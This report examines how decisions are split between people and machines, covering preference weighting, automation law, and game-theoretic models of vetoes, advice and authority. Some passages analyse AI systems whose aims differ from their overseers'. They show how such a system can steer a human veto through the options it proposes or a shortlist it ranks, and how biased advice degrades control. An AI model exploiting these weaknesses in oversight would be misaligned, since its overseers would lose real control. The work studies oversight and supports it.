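Choosing therefore involves two acts: setting the weights, and applying them to a case and committing to the result. A judge usually does both at once and may never state a weight. But a person can also set the weights in advance and leave a computer to apply them to later cases.

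### Telling a computer what to prefer

Yntema and Torgerson (1961), in *Man-Computer Cooperation in Decisions Requiring Common Sense*, proposed that a man tell the computer how he wants decisions made and that the computer then make them for him. They proposed this for systems that have to respond in real time, and perhaps for long-range planning too. They expected designers to come under pressure to build such systems within a few years, and thought that telling the computer the rules would often be easier than it looked.

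The proposal suits choices that are routine and numerous. Fischer (1972) adds a reason for it in *Four Methods for Assessing Multi-Attribute Utilities*. People who judge alternatives as a whole tend to consider only a few attributes, and their judgments become more erratic as the number of attributes grows.

Experiments over the next two decades tried several ways of giving a machine a person's preferences. The most direct is to ask the person to score each alternative on each attribute and to weight each attribute by its importance. The computer then multiplies each score by its weight and adds up the results for each alternative. The person can also state trade-offs by picking one attribute, such as money, and saying how much of it they would give up to improve each of the others.

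In *Telling a computer how to evaluate multidimensional situations* (1965), Yntema and Klem tested a method called interpolation between corners and considered the results satisfactory. A corner is an alternative with every attribute at either its best or its worst. The person rates only the corners, and the computer estimates the worth of the alternatives in between. Two attributes give four corners to rate, but ten give 1,024, so the method soon becomes laborious.

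The person can also judge a batch of cases without stating his rule. A statistician then fits a formula to his judgments, like the formulas that imitated people who evaluated students and psychiatric patients.

It is hard to check whether any of these methods recovers what a person values, because there is usually no correct answer to compare the result with. John and von Winterfeldt (1982), in *Learning and Recovering Additive and Multiplicative Value Functions*, therefore taught people a set of values first. Twenty students each guessed the prices of 100 imaginary diamonds from their size and quality. After each guess, a computer showed the "true" price, calculated from a hidden formula. A decision analyst who did not know the formula then questioned the students to work out what it was.

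In an earlier study of the same kind, the diamonds had four attributes, weighted 8:4:2:1. Simple ratings of importance recovered the weights as accurately as formal questions about trade-offs did. But those students had just learned the weights from a computer, whereas someone who has never thought about how much a flooded farm matters may not have a weight to report.

### An example with two attributes

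Suppose a town compares flood-defence schemes by the strength of the wall and the quality of the warning system, each scored from 0 to 1. The council rates having neither at 0, a perfect wall alone at 70, a perfect warning system alone at 60, and the two together at 100. The ratings for the wall alone and the warning system alone add up to more than 100 because a warning matters less behind a wall that will hold.

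With x for the wall and y for the warning system, interpolation between the corners gives:

Worth = 70x + 60y − 30xy

The last term is an interaction, meaning that the value of one attribute depends on the level of the other. An additive rule has no such term. If every combination of scores is equally common, the additive rule that fits best is:

Worth ≈ 7.5 + 55x + 45y

| Scheme | Wall | Warning | Worth from the corners | Worth from the additive rule |
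|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 0.9 | 0.1 | 66.3 | 61.5 |
| Central | 0.5 | 0.6 | 62.0 | 62.0 |
| South | 0.3 | 0.3 | 36.3 | 37.5 |

The two formulas correlate at 0.99 across all possible schemes. Yet a computer using the additive rule would pick Central, while the council's ratings put North 4.3 points ahead.

Yntema and Klem found that two clues help predict whether the machine has decided as the person would: whether the alternatives conflict and how far apart their calculated worths are. Two alternatives conflict when each is better on a different attribute. Central is better than South on both attributes, so the machine can safely choose between them. North and South conflict, but the additive rule puts them 24 points apart. North and Central also conflict and are only half a point apart, so the machine is quite likely to be wrong. Yntema and Klem suggested that it should return such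 decisions to the person.

The person would then set the weights and decide the close calls. In the example, a wrong choice in the close call would lose the council only 4.3 points out of 100.

### When an additive rule is good enough

Yntema and Torgerson tested additive rules on a problem where worth depended entirely on interactions between attributes. As Dawes recounts, they showed people ellipses that varied in size (i), elongation (j) and greyness (k), and gave each ellipse a worth of ij + jk + ik. People estimated the worth of each ellipse and then learned the true figure. Their estimates had an average correlation of 0.84 with the true values. Formulas built to imitate these estimates reached 0.89, and adding the three attributes with equal weights reached 0.97.

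Suppose each attribute runs from 1 to 7 and all combinations are equally common. One more point of size then adds j + k to the worth. That increase averages 8 and is never less than 2, so the interactions change how much an extra point adds, but a larger ellipse is always worth more. The separate effects of the three attributes account for 768 of the 816 units of variance in the worths, or 94%, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.97.

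An additive rule does worse when more of something is good in one case and bad in another. *Analyzing the Expert Judge* (Slovic, 1968) found such a preference in one of two stockbrokers who rated 128 invented companies on 11 factors. He liked a high dividend when a company's profit margin was falling, because it made up for poor earnings. When the margin was rising, he preferred a low dividend because he thought a company with good prospects would put its money into growth.

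The separate effects of the factors accounted for 72% of the variance in this broker's ratings and 80% in the other's, while interactions accounted for 7% and 5%. Slovic thought these percentages understated the interactions. On a second measure, based on how far each factor or combination moved the average rating, interactions accounted for 27% for one broker and 19% for the other.

A high correlation can also hide serious mistakes. In *The Devil Rides Again*, Birnbaum (1973) showed this with invented ratings of neurotic patients. The ratings followed a purely multiplicative rule based on two test scores, but an additive formula correlated 0.93 with them. Among patients with the highest score on the first test, the rating fell from 36 to 32 as the second score rose. The additive formula predicted a rise, so it would have ranked those patients in reverse order.

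A rule that ranks known outcomes correctly may still go wrong when a computer combines it with probabilities. Fischer compares two gambles, each with two equally likely results. The first pays either $5,000 and a new Volvo, or $10 and a rusty hubcap. The second pays either $5,000 and the hubcap, or $10 and the Volvo. An additive rule must value them equally, because each offers a half chance of every item. But most people Fischer informally asked preferred the second, which guarantees either the $5,000 or the Volvo.

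### Who supplies the weights

In 1974 the Denver police wanted to replace their ammunition with hollow-point bullets, which they thought would be better at stopping a person from shooting back. The American Civil Liberties Union and others objected that these bullets caused worse injuries. Both sides called ballistics experts and argued about particular bullets without first agreeing on what a bullet should do.

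Dawes describes how the psychologists Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman divided the question. Policymakers chose stopping power, the risk of serious injury and the risk to bystanders as the criteria. Ballistics experts then rated each bullet on all three. The policymakers could not agree on weights, so Hammond and Adelman suggested equal ones. The calculation led to a bullet that had more stopping power than the one in use and was less likely to injure people, and the city council accepted it.

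Equal weights were less neutral than they appear. The two kinds of risk were almost perfectly correlated across the bullets, so counting them separately gave harm about two-thirds of the total weight, rather than the half it would have had if the policymakers had listed it once. The weights probably mattered less than the separation of the two questions, since only eight bullets were worth considering whatever the weights. For every other bullet, some rival was at least as good on both stopping power and harm, and better on at least one.

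Yntema and Torgerson assumed that a machine would have no standard of worth until a person supplied one, but language models make choices even when nobody has given them weights. Collins, Mieczkowski and colleagues (2026) inferred the weights from the choices in *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work*. They asked 200 people to act as managers and assign tasks to an AI system or a human worker. The managers knew how accurate each would be and how much the human would enjoy the task compared with other work.

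On average, people treated one point of accuracy as worth about 3.5 points of enjoyment. If the AI was 10 points more accurate, the human's enjoyment of the task had to be about 35 points before people were as likely to choose the human as the AI. Of 21 language models given the same choices, 13 weighed accuracy against enjoyment significantly differently from people, and eight of those gave accuracy more weight.

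In a second experiment, with 600 people, the instructions also stated how much was at stake. People's rate rose from about 3 points of enjoyment at low stakes to about 6 at high stakes. The models' rates generally changed much more. At high stakes, 11 of them had rates above 20, so no amount of enjoyment in the experiment could outweigh a difference in accuracy.

The tasks were hypothetical, and the human rate is not necessarily the right one. But a manager who asks a language model to assign work without specifying a trade-off adopts the model's trade-off without having seen it, and switching to another model may change it.

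### Judgment when forecasts are cheap

The economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb argue in *Prediction Machines* (2018) that cheaper forecasts make it more valuable to know what outcomes are worth. They call working this out "judgment". They reason that when the price of one thing falls, people want more of the things they use with it, just as cheaper coffee raises the demand for cream.

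In a simplified version of the reservoir example, the operator can either hold the water or release it, and the chance of a storm is 0.3. Holding leads to a loss of 100 if there is a storm and no loss otherwise. Releasing floods some land whether or not the storm comes. Nobody has worked out how much that flooding matters, and a loss of 40 is as likely as a loss of 160.

Without a forecast of the particular day, holding has an expected cost of 30. This is less than either possible cost of a release, so the operator should hold, and learning the true cost of flooding the land would not change his decision. With a perfect forecast, he holds on dry days and needs to weigh the two options only when a storm is coming. If he knows that flooding the land costs 40, he releases the water. If he knows that it costs 160, he holds and accepts damage of 100. His average cost in a storm is then 70, compared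 with 100 if he does not know the true figure. Storms come three times in ten, so the forecast raises the value of judgment from zero to 0.3 × 30 = 9 units per occasion.

Suppose that working out the true figure takes 50 units of staff time. That would not be worthwhile for a single choice, but it would be if the same choice arose six times. The operator could then put the answer into a program and never consider it again. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb accept that judgment can be coded this way, and that a machine can learn to predict a person's judgments from enough examples. This leaves people to make the choices that are too rare or too new to code.

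Like Simon's argument from relative costs, this argument explains who will do the work most cheaply, but it gives no reason for a person to keep making a choice that a machine can make well for less.

### Wiener and Weizenbaum

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, worried that machines would apply the wrong weights too quickly for anyone to stop them. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he compared people controlling such machines to a driver who sees a wall too late to brake. If people cannot intervene in time, he wrote, they must be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". He imagined a machine that learned to fight a war by playing war games. If its rules for victory left out something the country cared about, the machine might win by those rules while destroying the country.

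The flood-defence formula has this fault on a smaller scale. The council rated walls and warnings but did not mention farmland, so farmland has a weight of zero. A computer that used the formula to design new schemes could sacrifice every farm in the valley for a slightly stronger wall. A council that read the plans before construction would notice. Yntema and Klem's safeguard, returning difficult cases to a person, also needs time, and it would not help here. Because the formula ignores farms, it may show no conflict between two schemes and a large gap in their worth, so the machine would not class the case as difficult.

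The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum objected on different grounds. He wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, in the 1960s, and was dismayed that some psychiatrists saw it as the beginning of automated treatment. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he distinguished deciding, which is computation and can be programmed, from choosing, which depends on judgment. In his terms, a computer that applies someone's weights is only deciding. A person using judgment can compare unlike things without first converting them to a common number, and draws on the experience of living a human life.

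He also argued that there are things computers ought not to do even if they can, such as acting as judges or psychiatrists. His argument doesn't depend on how well the machine performs, unlike Mintzberg's defence of intuition, which would fail if a program learned to do what managers do.

### The case for rules set in advance

One reply is that a rule is also a human choice, made earlier and written down. In 1970 Dawes suggested that a University of Oregon committee use a points system to divide cuts in fellowships among departments. He was told that "you can't systemize human judgment". Six months later the committee adopted such a system because it realised that it could not defend cuts based on intuition, either politically or ethically.

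A rule also gives the same answer whoever is on duty. The two stockbrokers considered their approaches similar, but their ratings of the same companies had a correlation of only 0.32, so a client's advice would have depended heavily on which of them gave it. People can also read a written rule and argue about its weights. They may learn less by asking an expert how he decides. One of the brokers gave a fairly inaccurate account of which factors had influenced him.

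This is a good answer to the objection that using a formula removes people from the decision, but a weaker one to Wiener, because a consistent rule with a wrong weight makes the same mistake every time. People also can't always read the rule. Collins and colleagues had to infer the language models' weights from their choices, and companies may keep their formulas secret.

The reply also leaves part of Weizenbaum's objection unanswered. The person who writes a rule makes a choice about the cases he foresees, but when a computer applies the rule to a case he never imagined, it is hard to say that anyone has judged that case.

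### Laws that reserve the choice for a person

Some laws now give people a right to human involvement in decisions, however well the machine performs. Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them.

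The exceptions are broad. An organisation may automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract, the person explicitly consents, or EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards. In the first two cases, the person can still request human intervention, give their view and contest the result. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording the article so that a company could rely on the contract exception even when a human could have made the decision.

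The word "solely" leaves open what happens when a machine supplies a forecast and a person formally makes the choice. The EU Court of Justice considered this on 7 December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it a poor score for her, and she asked the agency how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA outlined its method but kept the weights secret, and argued that the lender had made the decision.

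The court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to grant a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score almost always led to refusal. The EU court also reasoned that people would be less protected if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, because the lender usually could not explain the score and the agency would not have to. It therefore considered who had determined the result in practice as well as who had the formal right to decide. Under the ruling, Article 22 covers credit scores when lenders rely on them this heavily, though its exceptions may still permit them.

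In February 2025 the same court ruled in the case of an Austrian woman who had been refused a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month. It held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles behind her credit assessment, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. If the company claimed a trade secret, it had to give the information to a regulator or court, which would weigh the competing interests.

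Article 14 of the EU's AI Act instead regulates how companies design systems that the law classes as high-risk, including those used for hiring and credit scoring. People must be able to understand such a system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output when other evidence shows it is wrong. For most decisions, a person must be able to step in but need not make each choice. But when a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features, two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

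These requirements do not yet apply. An amending law moved their start date from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

California's legislators have concentrated on employment. In October 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have stopped employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers. He objected that its notice requirements would cover even harmless tools. Legislators returned to the idea in 2026 with a ban on firing decisions made by AI alone.

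A ban on decisions made by AI "alone" is easy to satisfy if a manager only has to sign a list of names. California's privacy regulator has addressed this problem in separate rules on automated decisions, including those about employment. Under these rules, which businesses must follow from January 2027, a person's involvement counts only if they know how to interpret the machine's output, review it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

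## How much control a final say gives

Many of these rules give a person the power to reject or change what a machine proposes. Game theory, the study of how parties choose when each considers what the other will do, offers a way to estimate what that power is worth when another party supplies the options or forecasts.

Economists and political scientists developed the models in this section to describe people and firms, such as officials facing voters or managers facing shareholders. The models fit a machine only if it has, or acts as if it has, aims that differ from the chooser's. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), for example, defines the bias of a generative AI system as the gap between its action and the best action for the average person. People with unusual preferences lose more by relying on such a system, because it adapts to them only partly.

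A machine's aim may also come from an instruction. In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (2026), researchers used one language model to play all the parties in a voting game and told each representative to maximise its own constituency's payoff. The aim may also come from the machine's owner, as when a booking site that earns commission ranks expensive hotels first. If a program reliably applies the chooser's own weights, there is no conflict of aims for these models to describe.

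### A single take-it-or-leave-it offer

In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (1978), Romer and Rosenthal studied referendums on public spending. Officials propose a budget, and voters can either approve it or accept a fallback set by law. Voters cannot propose a budget of their own.

Suppose a town council has to approve any new flood wall, and only the public works department can propose one. There is no wall at present. The council wants one 3 metres high, and the department wants 8 metres. The council will accept any height up to 6 metres, because a 6-metre wall is as far from the height it wants as no wall is. (Romer and Rosenthal assume that an indifferent voter says yes.) The department therefore proposes 6 metres. The council accepts but is no better off, since the wall is 3 metres too high instead of 3 metres too low. Its final say has prevented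 an 8-metre wall, but the department gets all the benefit of the agreement.

The result depends heavily on what happens if the council refuses.

| Existing wall (metres) | Heights the council accepts | Result | Distance from the council's 3 metres |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 6 | 6 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 to 5 | 5 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 to 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | only 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 to 5 | 5 | 2 |

If the existing wall is too low, then the lower it is, the higher the new one will be. Romer and Rosenthal give the example of a highway department that wants to replace a bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more the department can persuade voters to spend on the new one, although the old bridge's condition should not affect how large the new one needs to be.

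Romer and Rosenthal also found that voters can be better off when officials may spend some money without asking. If the department could build 2 metres without approval, the council would choose between 2 metres and the department's offer, and would accept nothing above 4. The result would be 1 metre from the council's ideal instead of 3. By the same reasoning, they warned that making agencies justify their budgets from zero might increase spending, because legislators would not let an essential service close.

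They proposed testing the model on Oregon school districts, each of which could raise a fixed amount without a vote. The amount depended on the district's taxes in 1916, so it varied widely for reasons unrelated to schools' current needs. The model predicts higher spending where the amount is low. They were still working on the test in 1978.

A designer who lets an operator reject a machine's proposal therefore also has to decide what happens after a rejection. At the reservoir, if rejecting the program's proposal means holding the water, at an expected cost of 30, the operator will accept a full release at 25. A program that favours full release can then get it accepted by leaving out the partial release, which has an expected cost of 16. If a rejection instead triggered a standing order for a partial release, the operator would reject the full release.

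### Rival proposers and the right to amend

A second proposer helps the council only if its aims differ from the first's. Suppose another department may also submit a plan, and the council picks the one it prefers. If the rival also wants 8 metres and cares only about the wall's height, it has no reason to offer less than 6, so the council still gets 6. A rival that wants 5 metres will offer 5, and the council will take it.

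If the rival wants only 1 metre, competition moves the two departments' offers towards the council's ideal of 3 metres. An offer of 1 metre beats an offer of 6 because it is 2 metres from the ideal rather than 3 metres. The first department can answer with 4.5, the rival with 2, and so on until one of them offers 3. Contractors who want the work and don't care about the height would also end up offering 3. In Romer and Rosenthal's comparison case, competition between candidates for votes similarly leads to the spending the median voter prefers.

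Two copies of one AI system are like the departments that both want 8 metres. Two different systems trained on similar data may be like them too, which is a reason to check how their proposals differ before counting the systems as competitors.

The right to amend is simpler. The council changes the height in the 6-metre plan to 3 metres and approves it. But it has to know that a 3-metre wall is feasible, and somebody has to work out the plans. The department can also avoid the amendment by proposing nothing. If there is already a 5-metre wall, and the department knows that the council would cut any new plan to 3 metres, it can keep the wall at 5 by not submitting one.

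### Advice from a party with other aims

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, considered a chooser who controls the options but depends on someone else for information. Suppose a hydrologist knows the right share of a reservoir to release, between 0 and 1, while the operator knows only that every share is equally likely to be right. The operator wants to release exactly the right share, but the hydrologist, who worries more about the dam, wants to release 0.1 more. Each one's loss is the squared difference between the share released and the share he wants. The hydrologist can send any message without penalty, and the operator cannot check it.

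The hydrologist can't simply report the right share. If the operator believed her, she would report 0.1 too much. If he expected that and subtracted 0.1, she would add 0.2. Her report can therefore be credible only if it is vague.

With a bias of 0.1, the most informative arrangement has two messages, "low" for shares below 0.3 and "high" for shares above it. The operator releases the average of the range he hears, which is 0.15 for "low" and 0.65 for "high". If the right share is exactly 0.3, the hydrologist wants 0.4, which is midway between the two releases, so she doesn't mind which message she sends. Below 0.3 she prefers the smaller release and above it the larger one, so she has no reason to mislead him.

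*Cheap Talk*, Dean's (2017) lecture notes on the model, shows that each range is longer than the one below it by four times the bias. Here the ranges are 0.3 and 0.7 long, a difference of 0.4. Three ranges are impossible, because if their lengths rose in steps of 0.4 and added up to 1, the shortest would have a negative length. With a bias of 0.3, even two ranges are impossible, because their lengths would have to differ by 1.2 while adding up to 1, so the hydrologist's advice conveys nothing.

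When the operator knows only that the right share lies in a range of length d, his expected loss, measured as squared error, is d²/12. Without advice, d is 1 and the loss is 0.083. With the two messages, the loss is 0.3 × 0.3²/12 + 0.7 × 0.7²/12, or 0.031. If the hydrologist decides herself, she always releases 0.1 too much, and the operator's loss is 0.1², or 0.010.

| Bias | Messages | Operator's loss with advice | Operator's loss if the hydrologist chooses |
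|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.016 | 0.003 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.031 | 0.010 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.061 | 0.040 |
| 0.3 | 1, which conveys nothing | 0.083 | 0.090 |

The figures for advice are the operator's best case. Dean points out that another outcome is always possible, in which the operator ignores every message and the hydrologist, knowing this, sends meaningless ones.

A forecasting program's bias may be easier to correct than the hydrologist's. If the program always reports 0.1 too much, the operator can discover this by comparing past reports with the results, then subtract 0.1 to get the exact value. The model applies if the program adapts to the correction, for example because its developer retrains it to produce reports that lead operators to release more.

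The result also changes if the operator can check the advice. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts this kind of advice with models in which the informed party can withhold facts but cannot lie about them. Suppose the hydrologist can either show a certified reading or stay silent. The operator can take silence to mean that the right share is 0. The hydrologist wants a larger release than he would then choose, so she shows the reading, and he chooses with full information. This works only if he knows that she has a reading.

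### When to give up the choice

Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, concludes that a chooser does better to hand over the decision than to ask for advice, unless the conflict of aims is large compared with his own uncertainty. In the example, the operator does better to hand the decision to the hydrologist up to a bias of about 0.29. Above that, he does better to keep it, because the hydrologist's bias causes more error than his own ignorance does. When the bias is 0.3, the average squared error is 0.083 if he keeps the decision and 0.090 if he hands it over.

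Dessein also finds that keeping a veto usually leaves the chooser worse off than delegating fully, unless the conflict is extreme. An informed party who might face a veto has a reason to propose what will be approved instead of what the facts support, so her proposals carry less information. A human veto added as a safeguard can therefore have a drawback.

The chooser can also limit the decision in advance. *Bayesian Persuasion under Bias Management* (2026) describes a branch of economics that studies this method, in which one party fixes the set of permitted actions and a better-informed party picks from it. Suppose the operator lets the hydrologist release any share up to a cap. The best cap is 1 minus her bias. With a bias of 0.1, a cap of 0.9 reduces his loss from 0.010 to 0.009. With a bias of 0.3, a cap of 0.7 gives a loss of 0.054, well below his loss from keeping the choice or giving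 it up entirely. When the cap holds her below the share she wants, it brings the release closer to the right share, and otherwise she can use what she knows.

*Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy* gives another exception to Dessein's result, in which a minister hears from a junior official through a senior one. If the two officials have opposite biases, the senior's filtering can make the junior's reports more informative. For some degrees of conflict, the minister then does better by listening than by delegating.

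These results concern one kind of decision at a time, and a machine that is good enough to set the reservoir gates may be a poor choice for deciding whose land to flood. Letting a machine decide everything requires much more. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) shows that it takes complete trust in the machine's beliefs if its values match the person's, and nearly perfect agreement on values if they don't match exactly.

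### Initiation, ratification and real authority

Firms have long divided decisions between those who propose and those who approve. In *Separation of Ownership and Control* (1983), the economists Eugene Fama and Michael Jensen listed four steps in a decision: initiation, ratification, implementation and monitoring. Initiation means producing proposals, and ratification means choosing which of them to carry out. Managers usually initiate and implement, while a board of directors ratifies and monitors. In this report's terms, initiation covers proposing and much of predicting, and ratification is the last part of choosing.

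Fama and Jensen argued that this separation protects owners when managers don't bear most of the financial effects of their decisions. An owner who runs a small shop with her own money needs no board. A machine bears no financial effects, so on this reasoning somebody else should always ratify what it initiates. But the council with the flood wall gained nothing from ratifying. A board has more power than that council because it also monitors the results and can dismiss the managers. An employer can likewise replace a program, as long as somebody measures how well its proposals turn out.

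*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In its model, a boss and a subordinate each try to learn how several projects would turn out. If the boss succeeds, she picks the project she likes best. If only the subordinate succeeds, he recommends his favourite, and she approves it because some of the other projects are disastrous and she can't tell which. She has formal authority in both cases, but real authority only in the first.

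Approving without understanding is therefore sensible for a boss who knows nothing more. Leaving aside the cost of learning, her expected gain is:

Gain = E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B

E is the probability that the boss is informed, and e is the probability that the subordinate is. B is the value to the boss of her favourite project, and α is the share of B she gets from the subordinate's favourite.

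Suppose a machine takes the subordinate's place, B is 100 and α is 0.6. Suppose also that being informed with probability E takes the boss time and effort equivalent to 100 × E². The table shows how much she should learn as the machine improves.

| Machine informed (e) | Boss informed (E) | Decisions the machine controls | Boss's gain after the cost of learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 35% | 33% | 42 |
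| 100% | 20% | 80% | 64 |

When the machine has better information, the boss has less reason to study the projects herself. The machine's share of control more than doubles, partly because of that information and partly because she checks less. She is still better off. Losing control harms her only if the projects the machine favours are worth less to her than she thought, but she is less likely to discover this because she studies them less.

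Aghion and Tirole list other conditions that shift real authority to the subordinate, including urgent decisions and a boss with too many subordinates to supervise. They mention outside members of a thesis jury, who usually have to accept the thesis if they take no interest until it arrives. Joshua Gans applied the point about overload to AI in slides for the Technology Policy Institute's *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2017). A person overseeing many situations may judge each one less well, and the machine then gains what he calls "real machine authority". *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about systems that propose the options and present the trade-offs, even where managers still have to approve the decision. In one model by the economists Deimen and Szalay, the informed party gets its way no matter who has the formal right to decide.

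Susan Athey, Kevin Bryan and Gans extended this work in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2020). They consider an organisation that can give a decision to an employee or to an AI. The AI's choices are closer to what the organisation wants, but the employee can find information that the AI lacks. He will make the effort to find it only if it is likely to affect the decision. When the organisation needs that effort, it has more reason to give him authority. It may also invest less in making the AI reliable, or adopt an AI that may be biased, because an AI that is nearly always right gives him little reason to make the effort.

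Suppose an AI knows the right answer in 60% of cases and the employee independently finds it in 50%. At least one of them then knows it in 80% of cases. If a better AI knows the answer in 70% of cases but the employee now finds it in only 20%, the figure falls to 76%. The model shows why people might reduce their effort this much, but experiments are needed to test whether they do. Miller (2020), in an article for Stanford's business school, also warns that giving AI too much authority can reduce people's motivation.

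### A shortlist fixed by an AI ranking

Suppose 200 people apply for a job, an AI system ranks them, and the hiring manager interviews the top three and appoints one. The manager has the final say. Reducing 200 applicants to one takes 7.6 bits of selection, by the measure Ashby used for the search for a plumber's number. The ranking accounts for 6.1 bits, by reducing 200 applicants to three, and the manager's choice among those three accounts for 1.6 (the two figures don't add up exactly because of rounding).

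What this costs depends on how far the ranking's criterion differs from the manager's. Suppose the system ranks applicants by technical skill, while the manager cares equally about their ability to teach junior staff. These are the top five in the ranking:

| Applicant | Technical skill | Teaching | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 3 | 13 |
| Ben | 9 | 3 | 12 |
| Carla | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| David | 7 | 9 | 16 |
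| Eva | 5 | 8 | 13 |

The manager appoints Ana, although David, who is not among the three candidates she sees, would have been better by 3 points. The manager has weighed the three correctly, and she cannot tell from their files that anyone is missing.

She could reject all three, but how much that right is worth depends on her fallback, as it did for the council. If starting again is worth 11 points to her, allowing for the delay, she appoints Ana at 13. If the post is urgent and starting again is worth only 7, she would accept even a list whose best candidate scored 8. An employer can strengthen her position by making delay less harmful, for instance by hiring temporary cover while she keeps looking.

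The right to add names to the shortlist would let her interview David, but only if she found him among the other 197 applicants. Reading their files at 15 minutes each would take about 49 hours. A manager with a dozen vacancies won't do that, so she would have real authority over only three names, despite her formal authority over the whole list. A tool for searching the applications for teaching experience might help her more than the right to add names. A second ranking based on teaching could also bring David to her attention, but another ranking by technical skill probably would not.

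The scores may be biased if the supplier earns a fee for each vacancy filled, because it then benefits when every candidate looks good. A manager who suspects this may read precise scores only as "strong" or "weak". Her employer can do better by comparing past appointees' scores with how well they worked. That comparison leaves out everyone the ranking excluded, just as court records don't show how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. The employer could fill this gap by also interviewing a few randomly chosen applicants for each vacancy. They would rarely include someone as good as David, but over many vacancies they would show what kind of applicant the ranking was dropping.

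If a group makes the appointment, the order of voting can matter too. Suppose one interviewer ranks the finalists Ana, Ben, Carla; another ranks them Ben, Carla, Ana; and a third ranks them Carla, Ana, Ben. Two of the three prefer Ana to Ben, two prefer Ben to Carla, and two prefer Carla to Ana. If the panel votes on two finalists and then compares the winner with the third, the finalist left out of the first vote gets the job. Interviewers who foresee this can vote tactically, but *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes* finds that the agenda still has considerable influence under common parliamentary procedures. A program that schedules the comparisons could therefore affect the result even if it doesn't score the candidates.

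*Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) sets out conditions for meaningful approval that would also suit a hiring manager. The person approving must be able to inspect the evidence and any objections, ask for further checks, and override the recommendation or refer it to someone else. The manager with three names may be able to do all of this for Ana, Ben and Carla but none of it for David.

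Somebody would also need to be able to explain David's rejection. *Transparency as Answerability* (Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang, 2026) presents a method for finding out which questions a system can answer for which people, and applies it to an AI recruitment tool that a municipality was assessing before use. A candidate may ask why he was rejected, a recruiter how the system produced the scores, and an auditor whether it treated everyone equally. An explanation of David's rejection would have to include how the system calculated his score, which the supplier may know, and the fact that the employer interviewed three people and not four, which only the employer knows.

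## What experiments show about people who decide with machine support

The model by Athey, Bryan and Gans predicts that people make less effort when a machine is nearly always right. Engineers and psychologists had a similar worry about automated plants and cockpits. Since the 1980s they have tested it by letting people work with a machine and then making it fail.

### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation makes two jobs harder for the people who operate a system such as a chemical plant: watching the machine and taking over when it fails. Engineers think operators are unreliable, so they automate as much of the work as they can and leave people these two jobs.

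Taking over from a machine requires skill, and people lose skills they don't use. An operator who controls a plant by hand every day makes a few small adjustments, while one who is out of practice overcorrects. The operator also needs to know what the plant is doing. Bainbridge noted that operators in manually controlled plants would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for the process. An operator who takes over in an emergency has no time for that, and probably needs more skill than on an ordinary shift.

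People are bad at watching for rare events, as Mackworth found in his clock experiments. If a computer is given decisions because it can consider more information more quickly than a person, the person supervising it also cannot check each decision in time and can judge only whether the result looks acceptable.

Bainbridge also pointed out that the first people to supervise automated plants had learned their skills by running the plants manually, which their successors would never have done. She concluded that the most reliable systems, which give operators the least practice, may need the most spending on training. If she was right, people should do well while a machine works and badly when it stops, and the gap should grow as more of the thinking is automated.

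### Dividing one task in ten ways

Kaber and Endsley, in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, describe an experiment in which 30 students played a computer game. Boxes moved towards the centre of a screen at different speeds. The students earned rewards for eliminating boxes and were penalised for any that reached the centre. There were too many boxes to eliminate them all, so the students had to plan which to take first.

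The researchers divided the game into monitoring, generating plans, selecting a plan and implementing it. These correspond to sensing, proposing, choosing and implementation, with no separate function for predicting. They tested ten divisions between the student and the computer, including these six:

| Arrangement | Proposes plans | Chooses a plan | Carries it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual control | student | student | student |
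| Batch processing | student | student | computer |
| Decision support | both | student | computer |
| Rigid system | computer | student | computer |
| Automated decision making | both | computer | computer |
| Full automation | computer | computer | computer |

Each student played four ten-minute trials. In two of them, the automation failed three times and the student had to play by hand for a minute. In the other two, the researchers froze the screen at random moments and asked what was happening in the game.

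While the computer was working properly, students dealt with the most boxes when they made the plans and the computer helped to carry them out, as in batch processing. They dealt with fewer when they and the computer both proposed plans. Endsley and Kaber report in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) that joint proposing was worse than having either the person or the computer propose alone. Kaber and Endsley suggest that joint proposing overloaded the students. As with the town's flood-defence schemes, considering more options takes time, and the boxes kept moving while the students decided.

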